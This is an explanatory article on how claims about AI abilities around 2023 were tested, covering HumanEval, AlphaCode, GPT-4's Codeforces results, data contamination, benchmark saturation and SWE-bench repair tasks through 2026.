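# What large AI models could do by 2023: software writing, the bar exam, protein structure prediction and image generation

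## What AI was said to be able to do by 2023, and how such claims are tested

Between 2020 and 2023, four results in artificial intelligence (AI) became standard evidence that the field was moving quickly: programs wrote working software, passed a simulated American bar exam (the licensing test for lawyers), predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and produced realistic pictures from written descriptions. Researchers, officials and journalists cited some or all of these results when they argued about how fast AI would improve and what governments should do about it.

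### Three lists of abilities

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019, "could not reliably count to ten". Only four years later, they wrote, AI systems could write software, generate photorealistic scenes on demand and give advice on intellectual topics. They added that AI had already surpassed people in a few narrow fields, including protein folding.

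The list supported an argument that AI could outperform people across many critical fields within the decade or the one after, given how far it had come in four years and that technology companies had the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The 24 signatories wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the final version published in *Science* in May 2024, dropped the comparison with GPT-2 and changed the protein claim to "predicting how proteins fold".

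*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives a longer and more hedged list of abilities. It says the most advanced systems could, "with varying degrees of success and reliability", write well-functioning code from plain-language instructions, score highly on school and undergraduate exams, translate, and summarise long documents. Officials wanted to show that the technology offered large opportunities and that its risks needed more research. They left out AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and DALL-E 3, which generates images, because neither can perform as wide a variety of tasks as a system like ChatGPT.

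The *New York Times* had published a similar list in August 2022. In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose (2022) described playing with the image generator DALL-E 2, then discussed AlphaFold, the text generator GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot, which completes programmers' code. Roose asked both sceptics and enthusiasts to pay closer attention, and wanted politicians to learn the basics of AI.

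None of the three mentions the bar exam. OpenAI claimed that its model GPT-4 could pass it when it launched the model in March 2023, and the claim is still made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, opens with a list of what leading systems can now do. Passing licensing exams in law and medicine comes first, and writing functional software comes second.

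The four headline results came in this order:

- 30 November 2020: DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, announces a solution to the problem of predicting protein shapes, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), after its program's results at an assessment called CASP14.
- June and July 2021: GitHub (2021) previews Copilot, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, report tests of Codex, the OpenAI system behind it.
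- April 2022: OpenAI presents DALL-E 2, and Google's image generator Imagen follows within the year.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI launches GPT-4 with a bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers", the claim at issue in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*.

### What kind of systems these are

All of these systems are neural networks, which are programs built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. In a network that processes photographs, the first layers typically respond to edges and the later ones to combinations such as faces.

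Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They start with more or less random values and run the network on an example. An algorithm then measures how far the output is from the right one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The examples are called the training data, and the adjustable numbers, mostly weights, are called parameters. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters. Developers choose the data and the learning procedure, but they can't tell what the finished network can do by looking at its parameters, so they have to test it.

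A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The right answer is whatever comes next in the document, so developers can train the model on vast amounts of text that nobody has labelled. To write something, the finished model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Computer code and law exam answers are both text, so one kind of system could produce both.

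Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models, which had been trained on general text, on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Companies also fine-tune models to follow instructions and behave as users expect.

In 2023, people used "large AI models" to refer to at least three kinds of system: language models, image generators and protein structure predictors. These differ in their inputs, outputs and training data. AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of the chain, and predicts its three-dimensional structure. DALL-E 2 uses diffusion, which starts with random pixels and refines them repeatedly until the picture matches a description. Classifications have shifted. The UK government treated AlphaFold and DALL-E 3 as narrow AI, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes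 DALL-E 3 and the later AlphaFold 3 among its examples of general-purpose AI, though in separate rows from the language systems. Under either classification, a better protein predictor is poor evidence about how well a chatbot reasons. A list of achievements that mixes the three shows that neural networks work on many problems, but not that any one system has become good at everything.

### Four questions to ask of a capability claim

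The general claim that AI can write software rests on particular tests. To judge it, a reader needs to know what task the testers set, whether the test was new to the system, who the comparison group was, and how closely the test resembles real software work.

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, distinguish the ability a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and scoring rule that stand in for it. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the rule is that the final answer must match exactly. A GSM8K score doesn't by itself support a claim about "reasoning". Coding tests have the same limitation. In the 2021 test of Codex, the model had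 to write single Python functions, each from a short description, and researchers ran about eight automatic checks on each one. Writing such functions is a real programming skill, but a much narrower one than building and maintaining a product.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and 28 other reviewers checked 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for this and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. About a fifth of the papers didn't define the ability being tested, and almost half of the definitions in the rest were contested.

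Whether a test was new matters because a model's training data may include questions or answers from older tests. This is called contamination, and it can inflate a score. Any material from before a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, may be included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise every answer, but they'll do better than students who never saw them.

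Comparing a model's results on older and newer questions can show whether it has memorised the answers. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that it regularly solved easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but solved none from after 12 September. The problems are unlikely to have become much harder in one week, so memorised solutions are the natural explanation. Few exams can be checked by date in this way. For other exams, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this misses any question that appears in the data with the names and numbers changed.

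Test designers can make it less likely that a model has already seen the answers by writing new problems, as Chen and colleagues did for Codex because public code already contained solutions to many existing exercises. But once a problem is published, later models may have trained on it. By early 2026, all the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the reference solution or the exact problem wording for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software repairs. Protein researchers have a cleaner test, which CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) describes. Teams receive the sequences of about 100 proteins while laboratories are still working out the shapes, and independent scientists assess the predictions.

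Using recent questions helps, but a question published last week may repeat an old one, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites research showing that recency alone does not keep a test free of contamination. According to the same literature review, contamination affects models to different degrees and need not change which of them ranks first. It therefore casts more doubt on a model's absolute score, such as 90%, than on a claim that one model outperforms another.

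Test results also depend on the comparison group. A percentile is the share of a stated comparison group that scored lower, so a score at the 90th percentile of one group may be near the middle of a stronger one. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reports an MIT researcher's objection that the group behind GPT-4's bar exam claim may have consisted of people who had already failed at least once. Hardly anyone predicts a protein's full structure unaided, and CASP compares programs with one another and with laboratory measurements, so "surpassed human abilities" describes the protein result only loosely. Bengio and colleagues compared the systems of 2023 with GPT-2, an older model, which is good evidence of fast progress but doesn't show how the newer systems compare with a competent professional. Only about a third of the papers that Bean and colleagues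 reviewed included a human baseline.

A test can also differ greatly from the job it is meant to represent. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that these questions resemble each other more than they resemble legal work. Professional exams also rely heavily on subject knowledge, where language models are strongest. The exams work for people partly because someone who knows the material usually has other skills that the exams don't test. There is no reason to assume the same of a program. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this mismatch between tests and real work an "evaluation gap", and cites a study in which an AI agent wrote functional code that still took people significant effort to make usable in a real project.

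Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, and many of those tests rejected correct solutions. The UK government said in 2023 that asking a model to work step by step, or connecting it to a calculator or web browser, can bring out abilities that an earlier evaluation missed. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system can't do something, particularly if the testers tried only one way of asking.

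### When a test stops separating systems

Even a sound benchmark has a limited life. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on a benchmark with $n$ questions, and estimate how much of the difference could be chance:

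$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

An index $S$ near 1 means that the top five systems are practically indistinguishable. On a benchmark with 164 questions, the index is about 0.96 if the best system scores 95% and the fifth 93%, but about 0.004 if the fifth scores only 60%. The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ where ordinary statistics would use $n$, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With $n$ itself, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking barely changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline finding that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated.

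Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference. Newer benchmarks can also saturate quickly. OpenAI later reported that leading models went from solving 23.3% to 80.3% of the public tasks in eight months on SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues give HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex in 2021, as an example of rapid saturation. They also note that saturation need not be a failure, because it can mean that the task is solved if the benchmark was valid. For HumanEval, that task is writing short, self-contained functions.

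## Codex, AlphaCode and GPT-4 on programming tests

GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from plain-English descriptions, although it wasn't trained specifically to program. Chen and colleagues guessed that a GPT model trained on a large amount of code would do far better, so they built Codex and wrote HumanEval to test it.

### Codex and HumanEval

In May 2020 the team collected Python files from 54 million public repositories, or project folders, on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which reduced the collection from 179 to 159 gigabytes. They then trained models with 12 million to 12 billion parameters on it. To their surprise, starting from a model that had already learned English made training faster but didn't improve the final results. They thought the code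 collection might be so large that the earlier training no longer mattered.

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model a short description of a Python function and the function's first line, which names it and its inputs. The model has to write the rest. The problems vary a lot in difficulty. The largest Codex model succeeded in about 90% of its attempts to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but in 17% of its attempts to write one that sums the odd numbers in even positions. In a third problem, the model is given a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and has to write the function that unscrambles it. Codex succeeded about once in 200 attempts.

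Some earlier researchers had graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, using scores such as BLEU. This works badly for programs because two correct solutions may share little text, even for a task as simple as adding 1 to every number in a list. A program that differs from the reference only in having a minus sign instead of a plus sign would score well but be wrong. When Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's answers, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped so heavily that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

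The team checked the programs by running them. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, each of which calls the function with a particular input and checks the output. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Programmers judge each other's work in much the same way, since most organisations expect new code to pass tests before they add it to a product. Because generated code can do unexpected things to the computer it runs on, the team ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the system.

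A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The score therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Generating exactly k programs and checking whether any of them works gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number of programs, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated:

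$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose k programs that are all wrong, divided by the number of ways to choose any k of the n programs. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that a random choice of k programs includes at least one correct one, and averaging this over all the problems gives the benchmark score.

Suppose that a model writes 10 programs, 3 of them are correct, and k is 2. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten programs, and 21 of those pairs contain only wrong programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Using the success rate of 0.3 to calculate 1 − 0.7² gives 0.51. This formula allows the same program to be chosen twice, and its answer is too low on average. In the actual tests, n, the number of programs written per problem, was 200, and k went up to 100.

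The main results on HumanEval were:

| Model | One program per problem | 100 programs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex (300 million) | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S (12 billion) | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower figure, 70.2%, for the largest Codex model with 100 programs. GPT-J is a free model from outside OpenAI, and about 8% of its training text came from GitHub. It did much better than GPT-3, and a Codex model with a twentieth of its parameters did about as well as GPT-J, so the kind of training data mattered a lot. Codex-S had extra training on correct, self-contained functions like those needed for HumanEval.

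The figures for 100 programs apply only if somebody can recognise a correct program among the failures, which in HumanEval means having the hidden tests. A programmer who wants a single suggestion has no such tests. When the researchers let Codex-S write 100 programs for each problem and kept only the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5% of the problems. That is better than a single attempt but 33 points below what perfect selection would achieve.

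Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer reads in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex did in one attempt. To find out what made a description hard, they took 13 simple operations on text, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and chained them into longer and longer instructions. Each added step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps in a row can usually program ten.

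Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. One prompt described a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex left w unchanged and returned only z times w. It also wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, even if the prompt asked for correct code, and this drop in quality was greater for larger models. This may be because the models were trained to continue a file plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a buggy file can contain more bugs.

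### Later scores and the problem of weak tests

Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave HumanEval scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, with one program per problem. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of HumanEval before it finished training the model. Researchers outside OpenAI had already nearly matched GPT-4's score with the weaker GPT-3.5, reaching 65.8% by adding CodeT, a method that uses generated tests to choose among generated programs.

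By then other researchers had found that wrong programs could pass HumanEval's tests. A function can handle all seven or eight test inputs and still fail on an empty list or a negative number. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, picked 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. About 30% of the programs were wrong. The error in a typical HumanEval score is probably smaller, because the model had up to 200 attempts at each problem, which gave it more chances to produce a wrong program that passed.

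*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) addressed the problem with EvalPlus, a framework that uses a language model to write new test inputs and then alters them to produce many more. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, keeps the original problems but adds roughly 764 tests to each, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the new tests lowered pass@k by up to 15% across 14 models, including GPT-4. The original scores were therefore too high, but even a drop of 15 percentage points would leave GPT-4 at 52%, well above Codex's score on the easier tests, so weak tests can't account for most of the improvement between 2021 and 2023.

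### AlphaCode

HumanEval mostly tests whether a model can turn a clear instruction into code. Programming contest problems are harder because the instructions don't say how to solve them. Codex solved 0.02% of the hardest group of problems in APPS, a benchmark that draws on contest sites, when it wrote one program per problem, and about 3% when it wrote 1,000.

DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests and tested it on Codeforces, which has more than 500,000 active users. In a typical contest, contestants get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem comes with a story, a precise description of the input and output, and one or more worked examples. Contestants write complete programs and submit them to a server, which runs them on hidden tests. The programs have to be fast as well as correct, and contestants lose points for wrong submissions.

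Li and colleagues use a problem called Backspace as an illustration. A person types a string of letters but may press backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the letter before it. The program has to decide whether the person could end up with a given second string. Each string can have up to 100,000 letters and the time limit is two seconds, so trying every combination of key presses would take far too long. AlphaCode instead wrote a program that starts at the end of both strings and works backwards. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they don't, it drops two letters from the first string, because one backspace removes both the letter it replaces and the letter before.

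The largest AlphaCode model had 41 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in 12 programming languages, then fine-tuned it on 13,328 contest problems with people's correct and incorrect solutions. All of the training data was public by 14 July 2021, before any of the evaluation problems appeared, so the model was trained only on information that was also available to human contestants.

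The model rarely gets a contest problem right on the first try, so AlphaCode relies on making a huge number of attempts and choosing well among them. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes up to a million programs for the problem, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, AlphaCode adds random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the prompt.
2. AlphaCode runs every program on the worked examples in the problem statement and discards those that fail. This removes about 99% of them. For roughly a tenth of the problems, nothing is left.
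3. A second model invents new test inputs. AlphaCode runs the surviving programs on these inputs and puts programs that give the same outputs into the same cluster.
4. AlphaCode submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a maximum of ten submissions.

AlphaCode clusters programs that give the same outputs on invented inputs, so it doesn't waste its ten submissions on programs that look different but do the same thing. It doesn't need the correct outputs for those inputs, because it only checks whether the programs agree. Starting with the largest cluster worked best in DeepMind's tests, probably because correct programs all behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many different ways.

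The share of problems solved rose with the number of programs:

| Programs per problem | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | not reported |

The figure that DeepMind highlighted, 34.2% of held-out validation problems, comes from the bottom row. The model hadn't trained on those problems, but DeepMind had used them to choose between versions of the system, which tends to inflate the result. The best figure on the separate test set is 29.6%. The table also shows that improving the score takes far more computation, since each tenfold increase in the number of programs added only two to six percentage points on the validation problems.

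Another reason to treat 34.2% as a generous estimate is that it counts programs a real contest would have rejected. The researchers had generated many additional tests, and when they checked 50 passing programs by hand, only 4% gave wrong answers. But 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limit.

For this reason, the results on Codeforces are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took all ten contests from December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants, ran AlphaCode as if it were competing live, and submitted its programs to the site. They call the contests simulated because they had to estimate the time penalties, which depend on how many computer chips are generating programs. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, meaning that 54.3% of participants did better, which puts it slightly below the middle. Its results ranged from the top 21% in its best contest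 to the top 74% in its worst.

Codeforces gives its users ratings similar to those in chess, and the team estimated AlphaCode's at 1238, higher than those of 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Its rank in contests was nevertheless below average because, according to the researchers, strong contestants take part more often, so the field in any one contest is better than the list of recent users. People who enter programming contests are also a small, self-selected group of programmers. AlphaCode had reached about the level of an ordinary contestant, which no earlier system had done, but it was far from the best people.

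DeepMind also checked whether AlphaCode was copying, and found that submitting complete solutions from the training data would not have solved any of the validation problems. This finding and the strict separation by date make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results.

### GPT-4 on Codeforces and LeetCode

A year after AlphaCode, GPT-4 received a Codeforces rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of users, and GPT-3.5 received 260. The easiest Codeforces problems are rated 800. The report that gave these ratings also placed GPT-4 in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

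GPT-4's average rating came from very uneven results. OpenAI used ten recent contests with about six problems each, and gave the model ten attempts at every problem. It then simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero. In its best contest, its rating was around 1300.

AlphaCode's rating of 1238, against 392 for GPT-4, shows how much a specialised system could gain from training for the task, making many attempts and checking them. Both systems could make ten submissions, but AlphaCode selected its ten from a very large number of programs after running them on each problem's examples. It had also trained on thousands of contest problems and could do nothing else, while GPT-4 was a general-purpose model. The ratings therefore do not show that AlphaCode contained the better language model.

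OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise the sort of questions that come up in job interviews:

| LeetCode problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

GPT-4 solved about three-quarters of the easy problems, a quarter of the medium ones and one in fifteen of the hard ones. Its score of 67% on HumanEval is a fair indication of how well it wrote short functions, but not of how well it could work out a difficult algorithm.

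### Old problems and new problems

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Horace He, one of the researchers behind APPS, tried it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor ran their own test and found that the drop in performance came in September 2021, the month of GPT-4's training cutoff. They also gave the model just the title of a Codeforces problem, and it responded with a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. The model had no internet access, so it must have memorised the connection.

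These were small, informal tests. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, repeated the comparison with nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems published between 2010 and 2023. They had GPT-4 write one program for each problem, always taking the most probable next piece of text, and submitted the programs to the site. The share it solved was:

| Difficulty | Up to September 2021 | After September 2021 |
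|---|---|---|
| Easy (800–1100) | 81.42% | 11.73% |
| Medium (1200–1600) | 43.72% | 0% |
| Hard (1700–2400) | 11.41% | 0% |

Giving GPT-4 five attempts at each problem didn't close the gap. It solved 94% of the older easy problems at least once, but only 20% of the newer ones. Huang and colleagues also asked it to reason step by step and simplified the problem statements, but neither helped consistently. Two freely available coding models also did worse on easy problems from after March 2023. DeepSeek-Coder's success rate fell from 33% to 9% and CodeLlama's from 10% to 5%.

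About 70% of GPT-4's failures were wrong answers on the first test, which is usually the worked example in the problem statement the model had just read. Running each program on the example before submitting it, as AlphaCode's filter did, would have caught these mistakes, but GPT-4 would still have needed to write a correct program.

Harder problems seem unlikely to explain the drop after the cutoff. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, found that the example inputs in newer Codeforces problems had a median length of 38 characters, compared with 18 before the cutoff, which hints that the newer problems were harder. But Huang and colleagues compared problems within the same difficulty band, and Codeforces bases its difficulty ratings on how well people did in the contest. It is hard to see why problems equally difficult for people would suddenly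 become so much harder for GPT-4 in the month its training data ended.

Roberts and colleagues also tested for memorisation more directly. They reasoned that if GPT-4 had learned solutions from GitHub, it should do better on problems that appear there often, but only on those published before the cutoff. They counted how often GitHub repositories mentioned each of 6,738 older and 1,378 newer Codeforces problems, and measured the share of each problem's tests that GPT-4's program passed. They also accounted for each problem's difficulty.

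For the older problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. For the newer problems, the effect was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4% either way. Contamination would produce this pattern. If popular problems were just easier for the model, the effect should have appeared after the cutoff too. The researchers acknowledge that something else could have influenced both the number of mentions and GPT-4's performance, but it would also have to explain why the connection disappeared for the newer problems.

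The same study tested GPT-4 on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 puzzles published after the cutoff. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked GPT-4 for only the answer. People normally solve these puzzles by writing and running a program, and few could solve them without one.

GPT-4 still solved about one in eight of the new easy problems, which suggests that it could do more than repeat memorized solutions. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also did better on easy new problems than on difficult ones, as people do. But GPT-4's success rate on old easy problems was about seven times its rate on new ones, so anyone who judged it by old contest problems would have badly overestimated it.

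OpenAI checked for contamination by searching GPT-4's training data for short strings from each question. The company acknowledged that this method could miss reworded questions. The check also ignored the answers, which is a serious gap for programming problems because, as Roberts and colleagues point out, people often post their solutions on GitHub without the problem statement. OpenAI didn't run the check on the smaller dataset it used to fine-tune GPT-4 after the main training, though it thought contamination there was unlikely.

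The check found no contamination in the LeetCode or Codeforces problems. This is only weak evidence for LeetCode, because the method could miss contamination. The Codeforces score is more trustworthy because OpenAI used recent contests, whose solutions GPT-4 couldn't have memorised, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that contamination hadn't affected the published result. The rating of 392 was low because the test was fair, and it is consistent with the 11.73% that Huang and colleagues found for new easy problems.

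Chen and colleagues published the HumanEval problems on GitHub in July 2021, two months before GPT-4's training cutoff. OpenAI's contamination check flagged 25% of them. Without those problems, GPT-4's score fell only from 67.0% to 65.58%, which suggests that contamination made little difference, although the check may have missed some contaminated problems.

### HumanEval and programming contests in 2025 and 2026

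The best models reached 95% on HumanEval in 2024 or 2025, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, and most of the remaining errors come from faults in the benchmark rather than in the models. Researchers comparing the best systems have largely moved to software repair tests such as SWE-bench, but HumanEval+ is still useful for other research. In September 2026, for example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* used it to study how a prompt's wording affects the code a model writes.

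Programming contests remained difficult for longer, and because their problems are new, memorised answers are much less of a concern. In September 2025, the best university teams met at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the students' five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. OpenAI said this would have won the contest. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

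In 2025, people still had an advantage in one kind of programming contest, the heuristic contest, in which contestants spend hours improving their score on an optimisation problem for which nobody knows the best answer. In the heuristic contest at the 2025 World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, a programmer known as Psyho beat OpenAI's second-placed model by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* Sakana AI later reported that its ALE-Agent, which combines several companies' models, had come first in a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 people.

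Humans had lost their advantage by the 2026 World Tour Finals. The organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would suit people, but OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The next day the system solved all five problems in the algorithm contest, including two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* notes that OpenAI sponsored the event and that its system took part in an exhibition match. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the result, since the system faced the same problems as some of the best competitive programmers.

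The International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, produced a similar result in August 2026. Nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and regions took part, and the winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 points out of 600, according to *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a model called Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 on the same problems, with the same time, submission limits and internet restrictions as the students. A gold medal required 361.12 points.

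These rules don't make the contest fully equal, because a system can use many chips to try many programs at once, as both AlphaCode and the Nemotron work did. Nemotron's GenCorrect method generates a variety of solutions, evaluates them and uses the feedback to write better ones, whereas AlphaCode could only choose among the programs it already had. Ginsburg measured the benefit with a smaller model on the 2025 olympiad's problems. Further training on contest problems raised the model's score from 130 points to 291, and adding GenCorrect raised it to 468, above the gold medal threshold of 438.3.

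## GitHub Copilot and coding agents in real software work

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing software, often in projects with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Contest problems and short functions resemble only part of that work. Since 2021, AI tools have gone from suggesting the next few lines of code to taking a bug report and returning a finished fix. Researchers have tried to measure whether the tools can do such work and how much they help their users.

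### From code completion to coding agents

GitHub made Copilot generally available in June 2022, a year after the preview. It ran inside the programmer's code editor. As the programmer typed, Copilot used the surrounding code and comments as a prompt for Codex and suggested how to continue, sometimes with a whole function. The programmer could accept the suggestion, change it or ignore it. Copilot didn't run the code, so it couldn't test whether its suggestions worked.

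A coding agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The developer describes a task in words, and the agent searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again. The agent uses the results to decide what to change next, whereas AlphaCode ran its programs only to choose among them.

According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), agents that work in the editor while the developer watches spread from early 2025, and in May 2025 GitHub introduced one that works alone. A developer assigns it an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature), as they would to a colleague. The agent works on a remote computer, saves its changes in batches called commits, and opens a pull request, which asks people to review the changes and merge them into the main version. Developers later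 package the project into numbered releases for users.

### SWE-bench: repairing real projects

In *SWE-bench* (October 2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models could fix real GitHub issues. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept the 2,294 cases where at least one test went from failing to passing.

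The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. Its changes have to make the failing tests pass without breaking features that already worked. A median of 51 further tests check those features. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the original programmer's repair added or removed about 33 lines.

Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the issues. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the GPT-4 model that had passed 67% of HumanEval, solved 1.31%. Neither model worked as an agent. A simple search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model had to write its repair in one go. In one setting, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the cases. Finding the right place was only part of the difficulty, though. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it still solved only 4.8%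 of the issues, and cutting those files down to the lines around the repair raised this to 5.9%.

Scores rose quickly once developers connected better models to tools. Most companies reported results on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems left after software engineers hired by OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the originals and removed faulty ones. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's documentation.

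The rise from 2% to 95% overstates how much the models improved, since the later systems had tools and a cleaner set of problems, and some had been trained on answers. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of this contamination and the faulty problems its audit found. In one of those problems, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Another problem requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

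These faults make the 2026 scores look suspiciously high. In the audit, OpenAI judged about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, to be extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone. A model that scores 95% fails only about 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of the missing details may have been possible to infer from the style of the surrounding code, but memorized solutions are the more likely explanation for many of these passes.

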